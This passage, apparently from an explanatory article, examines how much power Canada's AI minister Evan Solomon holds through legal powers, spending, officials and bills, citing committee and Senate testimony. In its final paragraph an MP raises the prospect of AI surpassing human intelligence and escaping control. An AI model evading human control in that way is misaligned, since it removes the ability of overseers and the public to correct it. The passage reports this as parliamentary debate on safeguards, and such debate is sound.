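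The same writer argues that the Canadian Digital Service built good tools but had no authority to make departments use them. Its message-sending service, GC Notify, has sent more than 387 million messages for nearly 1,000 programs, so departments will adopt a shared tool that suits them. Digital Transformation Canada could have the authority, which Solomon lacks, to push reluctant departments to adopt shared tools.

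### An earlier digital minister

From July 2018 to October 2021, Canada had a Minister of Digital Government, who was responsible for Shared Services Canada and the Treasury Board Secretariat's digital programs. The first minister, Scott Brison, was already president of the Treasury Board and kept that job. The government did not create a new ministry for him, according to IT World Canada's *New minister of digital government gets thumbs up from Trudeau, ITAC*, and it did not create one for Solomon either. But Brison had two responsibilities that Solomon lacks. He led the Treasury Board, the committee that set the rules, and oversaw Shared Services Canada, which ran the computers.

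Even that arrangement had trouble producing change. By 2021 Joyce Murray was the minister and a colleague was president of the Treasury Board. Murray's team asked the Canadian Digital Service, the Chief Information Officer's office and Shared Services Canada to work out a common digital strategy. Boots (2026), who worked at the Canadian Digital Service at the time, recalls in *I hoped the system would have had more capacity for institutional reform* that the three had about 100, 400 and 8,000 staff respectively, and different priorities. Boots says the effort has still not paid off. The government abolished Murray's post in October 2021 and gave Shared Services Canada back to the public services minister.

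### The Cohere agreement

On 19 August 2025, Solomon and Lightbound signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Toronto company that develops large language models. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025), the memorandum's purpose is to "explore opportunities" to use AI across the government and to help Canada sell AI abroad. Cohere (2025) described it more ambitiously, as an agreement to "transform the public sector".

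The agreement is non-binding, and the government had awarded no contracts under it when the ministers signed it, Solomon's press secretary told BetaKit (*Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses within government*). Ottawa had not promised any money either, according to Hemmadi's *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* (2025).

In April 2026 Solomon told senators that the Treasury Board had also signed the memorandum. The government's announcement names only him and Lightbound, so he may have been thinking of the board's general involvement in procurement. He also said that results would come "very soon as we procure from them". By September the government had made some small purchases from Cohere for pilots or tests, according to *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency* (Hemmadi, 2026).

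A similar agreement with Coveo, a Quebec AI company, followed in December 2025. Shared Services Canada and ISED represented the government (Government of Canada, 2025). The pairing makes sense because ISED supports the AI industry and Shared Services Canada buys and runs technology.

Departments do not need a memorandum to try a company's software. Before August 2025, ISED's technology unit was testing a Cohere model in ParlBrief, a tool that transcribes and summarises parliamentary committee meetings. ParlBrief makes no decisions about individuals, so the directive on automated decisions would not normally cover it.

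If Employment and Social Development Canada wanted a Cohere model to recommend which benefit claims to approve, the department would decide whether to use it, and its minister would answer for the program. Digital Transformation Canada would probably arrange the contract and the computing, although the department might make a small purchase itself. For a large project, the Treasury Board would have to approve the spending. Before launch, the department would have to complete and publish an impact assessment, and the tool would have to work in both official languages.

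Pichette's past ties to Cohere could complicate a large federal contract with the company. As a venture capitalist, he led his firm's investment in Cohere, and as a member of Solomon's AI task force he urged the government to make it the "national LLM champion" and give it large contracts, Hemmadi reports. He also sat on Cohere's board from 2025 until September 2026. He told MPs in November that he had "cut all ties" with the company and was working with the ethics commissioner, according to The Canadian Press' *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026). He remains a passive shareholder in the venture capital firm and is setting up a blind trust. If Cohere wins major federal work, its competitors will have reason to ask who made the decision. Formally, the decision would involve Lightbound's organisation, the department using the tool and perhaps the Treasury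 Board, but the contract would not need Solomon's signature.

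## What officials and critics say about Solomon's power

The best-known comments on Solomon's power were predictions made within days of his appointment in May 2025, when nobody outside government knew how he and Joly would divide the work. Solomon's 2026 testimony before two House of Commons committees and the Senate is better evidence.

A minister can change policy mainly by using legal powers, spending money, directing officials, and sponsoring bills or cabinet proposals. Solomon has much more power to do some of these things than others, so people who call him weak and those who call him central can both be partly right.

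### Forecasts from May 2025

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the new role "operationally murky". The industry department had introduced the last AI bill, Canadian Heritage had a large part in copyright, and Public Safety, Justice and the Treasury Board were also involved. Geist argued in *Solomon's Choice* that when departments share a file, officials take a long time to reach consensus and often protect their turf at the expense of good policy. He therefore expected delay, though he thought Solomon had a chance to avoid it. He also doubted that money would give Solomon much influence, because federal spending would never be more than a "rounding error" in worldwide AI investment.

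Florian Martin-Bariteau, also a law professor at the University of Ottawa, welcomed the post but blamed Canada's lack of a coherent digital policy on the spreading of digital files across departments, The Canadian Press reported. In The Hill Times' *Researcher, advocacy group hoping for 'cabinet co-ordination' on digital files*, he gave the example of two departments under the previous government that proposed different regulators for the same problem, how online platforms use algorithms and moderate content. The government has since done better on this point, as Bills C-34 and C-36 would share one commission despite having different sponsors.

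Matt Hatfield, the executive director of OpenMedia, saw an advantage in putting "a bit more space" between AI and ISED. He brought up the failed AI bill and wanted thorough public consultation before any new attempt. Solomon's separate title may have created some political distance, but ISED has been the only department designated to support him since July 2025, so his advice on AI law comes from the same department as before.

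Ryan Grant, a Queen's University professor who specialises in AI and supercomputing, was not worried that Solomon had no department, because ISED already had people following AI, a group Grant expected to grow. Benjamin Bergen of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents technology companies, welcomed Solomon's appointment as a sign that the country needed to "move faster and think bigger". The Canadian Telecommunications Association congratulated Joly, who holds the telecom powers, and promised to work with her.

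Solomon is also a full minister, which ranks him above the secretaries of state appointed the same day. His rank helps him in cabinet, but it does not by itself give him a budget or statute.

### Legal power

On 2 February 2026, Bloc Québécois MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas asked whether the government could immediately suspend the use of a dangerous AI system if one turned up the next morning, and whether the law contained a clear way to shut it down. He was questioning Mark Schaan, an associate deputy minister of the Department of Industry, who had appeared beside Solomon that afternoon.

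"It depends on the type of harm and the sector," Schaan replied, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence Number 022* (2026). He said that many laws affect digital activities and that he could not answer hypothetically for every technology in every area. Blanchette-Joncas asked him to send a written answer as well.

A few minutes earlier, Schaan had listed some of the laws he meant, including privacy and health laws, the federal bank regulator's guidelines and some transport rules. Three days later, he defended this approach before the ethics committee. He said that whether Canada needs a general AI law is an "open debate" and that existing regulators can deal with many harms, according to the committee's *Evidence Number 026* (2026). For example, the officials who examine medical devices could learn to judge the safety of devices that use AI.

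The government presumably has no general power to shut down AI systems, since Schaan did not mention one. Sector laws may work well for a medical device or a bank's lending software, but it is less clear which would cover a general-purpose chatbot. Other ministers or independent regulators are responsible for most of these laws. Even if Solomon had his own department, Parliament would still have to create a general shutdown power.

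Without such a power, Solomon has relied on public pressure. After a tragedy in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raised questions about how OpenAI handles threats it detects, he summoned the company to Ottawa within 48 hours and then demanded a meeting with its chief executive, Sam Altman. He told senators in April that he had made five requests, according to the Senate of Canada transcript. Among other things, he wanted OpenAI to do the following:

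- report threats directly to the RCMP, Canada's national police, because its system had reported to the FBI;
- consult Canadian mental health and legal experts when deciding whether to escalate a case;
- reassess the cases it had flagged over the past year;
- let the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine its safety protocols.

Solomon got his meeting with Altman, and by April the institute was looking at OpenAI's systems, but he had requested these steps rather than ordered them. Senator Chantal Petitclerc reminded him of his public warning to "protect our children or the hammer comes down" and asked what he was doing within his own responsibility. He cited three measures that were not yet law: his own coming privacy bill and two from colleagues, a justice bill and Miller's work on online harms.

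Senator Claude Carignan wanted Canadian agencies to have access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic had held the model back from public release and was giving selected organisations access so they could test their own defences. Solomon had met the company's leaders that morning and called the talks productive, but he would not say whether Canada had been given access.

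### Money

When Liberal MP Linda Lapointe asked Solomon at the ethics committee whether he had enough money for the government's computing plans, he said yes and pointed to the $700 million AI Compute Challenge, which supports data centres. He also often cites the $300 million AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for computing power and drew more than 1,000 applicants. Both are ISED programs under the federal compute strategy, so Joly remains formally responsible for paying out the money.

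Solomon has less control over some of the other sums he mentions. He told senators about a 13-year, $1.7 billion plan to attract leading researchers, but Schaan told the ethics committee that universities and the federal research councils are carrying it out. When asked about power for data centres, Solomon has also cited $2 billion in federal money for a nuclear project at Darlington, Ontario. Adding up the figures he cites would therefore greatly overstate his budget.

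The money most clearly under Solomon's control is at FedDev Ontario, his regional agency. He told the science committee that the agency had put more than $420 million into projects that involved adopting AI over the past decade. That averages about $42 million a year, and most of it came before he was minister.

Conservative MP Michael Cooper attacked Solomon over a $240 million federal award to Cohere. Cooper said the money had gone to CoreWeave, an American company, to build and operate a data centre, and asked why the government had not insisted on a Canadian builder. Solomon answered that he was proud to support Cohere and was "not here to tell CEOs how to build a business". Solomon had to defend the award as minister, but it was made before his appointment (Cooper cited a newspaper article about it from December 2024), so the episode shows little about his power over spending.

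Schaan came closest to saying that Solomon has his own spending authority when Conservative MP Tony Baldinelli asked about the government's memorandum with Cohere. Schaan said the document was not public and departments would buy Cohere's products through their normal processes. He added that Solomon and Lightbound, who had signed the memorandum, "have authorities within their own accountabilities" to go through procurement. He did not say what Solomon's authorities were, and he may have been thinking of FedDev Ontario. Baldinelli called the answer "great government-speak" and said somebody watching at home would have no idea what it meant.

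### Officials

Conservative Senator Denise Batters asked Solomon in April whether his political office might be several times larger than his bureaucracy. As far as she could tell, he had about 17 political staff, but no deputy minister as such and only a few public servants assigned directly to him. The Hill Times' *A rundown of the humans behind AI Minister Solomon's shop* had counted 14 political staff before Parliament's fall 2025 sitting.

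Solomon did not dispute the numbers. He said his ministry "falls under" ISED and that he had the full support of its public servants. He introduced Schaan as "deputy minister", a more senior title than committee records gave Schaan in February. He joked that he was delighted to hear a senator worry about too few bureaucrats.

Batters was right that Solomon lacks an organisation of his own, but counting only the people assigned directly to him understates the help he gets. In 2025 his public consultation on the AI strategy drew more than 11,000 responses, and he called it the largest in ISED's history. Officials used an AI tool to summarise the responses in about eight days, which he said would otherwise have taken at least eight months. On this evidence, Grant was right that ISED could support an AI minister.

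Luc Thériault, a Bloc MP on the ethics committee, read from a letter in which 160 academics, lawyers and organisations objected to the short deadline and to a survey that they said put business interests first. He also quoted a professor who worried that AI summaries would introduce their own biases. Solomon replied that people had reviewed the work and that the summaries had not determined the outcome.

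Solomon has to share these officials. Schaan told the ethics committee that he is also the director of investments under the Investment Canada Act, the law on foreign investment, and he has testified alongside Joly. No one at these hearings described a case in which the two ministers' demands on Schaan's time had clashed. Solomon would have no power to settle such a dispute.

Members of Parliament get confused about whom Solomon's officials work for. Blanchette-Joncas moved that the science committee order documents from the Department of Industry and "the Department of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation", the second of which does not exist. A Liberal member proposed an amendment and left the name in. Solomon has added to the confusion by telling both Commons committees that he had brought officials from "my department".

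Solomon has said little about how he and Joly work together. He told senators that they had co-hosted a G7 meeting, and told the science committee that FedDev Ontario was helping the auto and steel industries "alongside" her. These examples of cooperation don't show what happens when the two ministers disagree, and nobody at the two February hearings or in the Senate asked him about that.

### Bills and cabinet proposals

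By mid-2026 some observers saw Solomon as powerful. Soltys (2026), in *Q&A*, placed him "at the centre" of a flurry of federal technology policy, including the AI strategy and new laws on privacy, deepfakes, social media and online surveillance. That fairly describes his public role, but he sponsors only the privacy bill, not the deepfake or social media bills.

Justice Minister Sean Fraser's Bill C-16 would make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, but it also contains sentencing provisions that the Conservatives oppose. At the ethics committee, Conservative MP Michael Barrett said his party would help pass the parts that everyone supported if the bill was split. Solomon liked the spirit of the offer and promised to pass it on, but said, "I'm not going to negotiate on behalf of the justice minister."

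Solomon has more control over privacy law. He told senators in April that he was "in charge of" updating it, and he introduced Bill C-36 two months later. He also told the science committee that Carney had asked him and the department to speed up the AI strategy. Sponsoring bills and cabinet proposals is the strongest of his four levers. He can do this without a department of his own, but like any minister, he needs cabinet's agreement.

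Geist's forecast of delay looks partly right. In February 2026 Solomon said he would launch the strategy that quarter and hoped to introduce the privacy bill, C-36, by then too. Carney launched the strategy on 4 June and the bill followed on 15 June, both more than two months late. But there is no proof that turf battles caused the delays. Solomon said he did not want to rush the bill, and it may have had to wait for Miller, whose own bill would create the regulator C-36 depends on. Solomon also said the strategy was well over a year ahead of its original schedule.

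Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy "very short on details" when it appeared, according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. It is unclear whether a stronger minister would have produced a more detailed one, because any AI minister would need agreement from the finance minister and the rest of cabinet to set firm dates or commit new money.

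Carney's support probably matters more to Solomon's influence than any of this, but outsiders can see only part of it. When Batters asked for a copy of the goals Solomon had sent Carney in reply to the 2025 mandate letter, Solomon talked about the coming strategy and did not agree to provide the copy. In public, at least, the two men are still working together. Both have been pushing for a global AI safety board, and *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Solomon told reporters on 3 December 2026 that the need for it was urgent.

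### Limits any AI minister would face

Some of the complaints put to Solomon are about electricity and have nothing to do with his lack of a department. Baldinelli told him that a single data centre could need 300 megawatts, as much as the small reactor under construction at Darlington can produce. Gabriel Hardy, another Conservative, asked whether households would pay more for electricity. Solomon told both that provincial regulators decide who gets power and at what price. Alberta had released 1,200 megawatts for data centres and British Columbia about 300, without needing his approval. The federal government can help pay for new generation, but provinces would still regulate the grid even if the AI ministry were larger.

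Solomon also has no authority over other ministers' organisations. Conservatives on both committees asked about Charlie, an $18 million chatbot at the Canada Revenue Agency. One said the Auditor General had asked it six questions and it got two right. Solomon told the science committee that he did not know the figures and that the agency was not subject to the same Treasury Board rules as most of the public service. He could have condemned the result more plainly, but even an AI minister with a full department would have had to ask the minister responsible for the agency to fix the chatbot.

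Thériault raised the possibility that AI will surpass human intelligence and escape control. He asked whether Solomon would support a pause in development and work with other countries to prevent this. Solomon pointed to the $50 million AI Safety Institute and did not commit to either. Later in the meeting, Thériault told Schaan that Canada could not do it alone. Parliament could pass a law restricting what companies build or sell in Canada, but most leading developers are in the United States and China, so even an AI minister with every domestic power would need other governments to agree.
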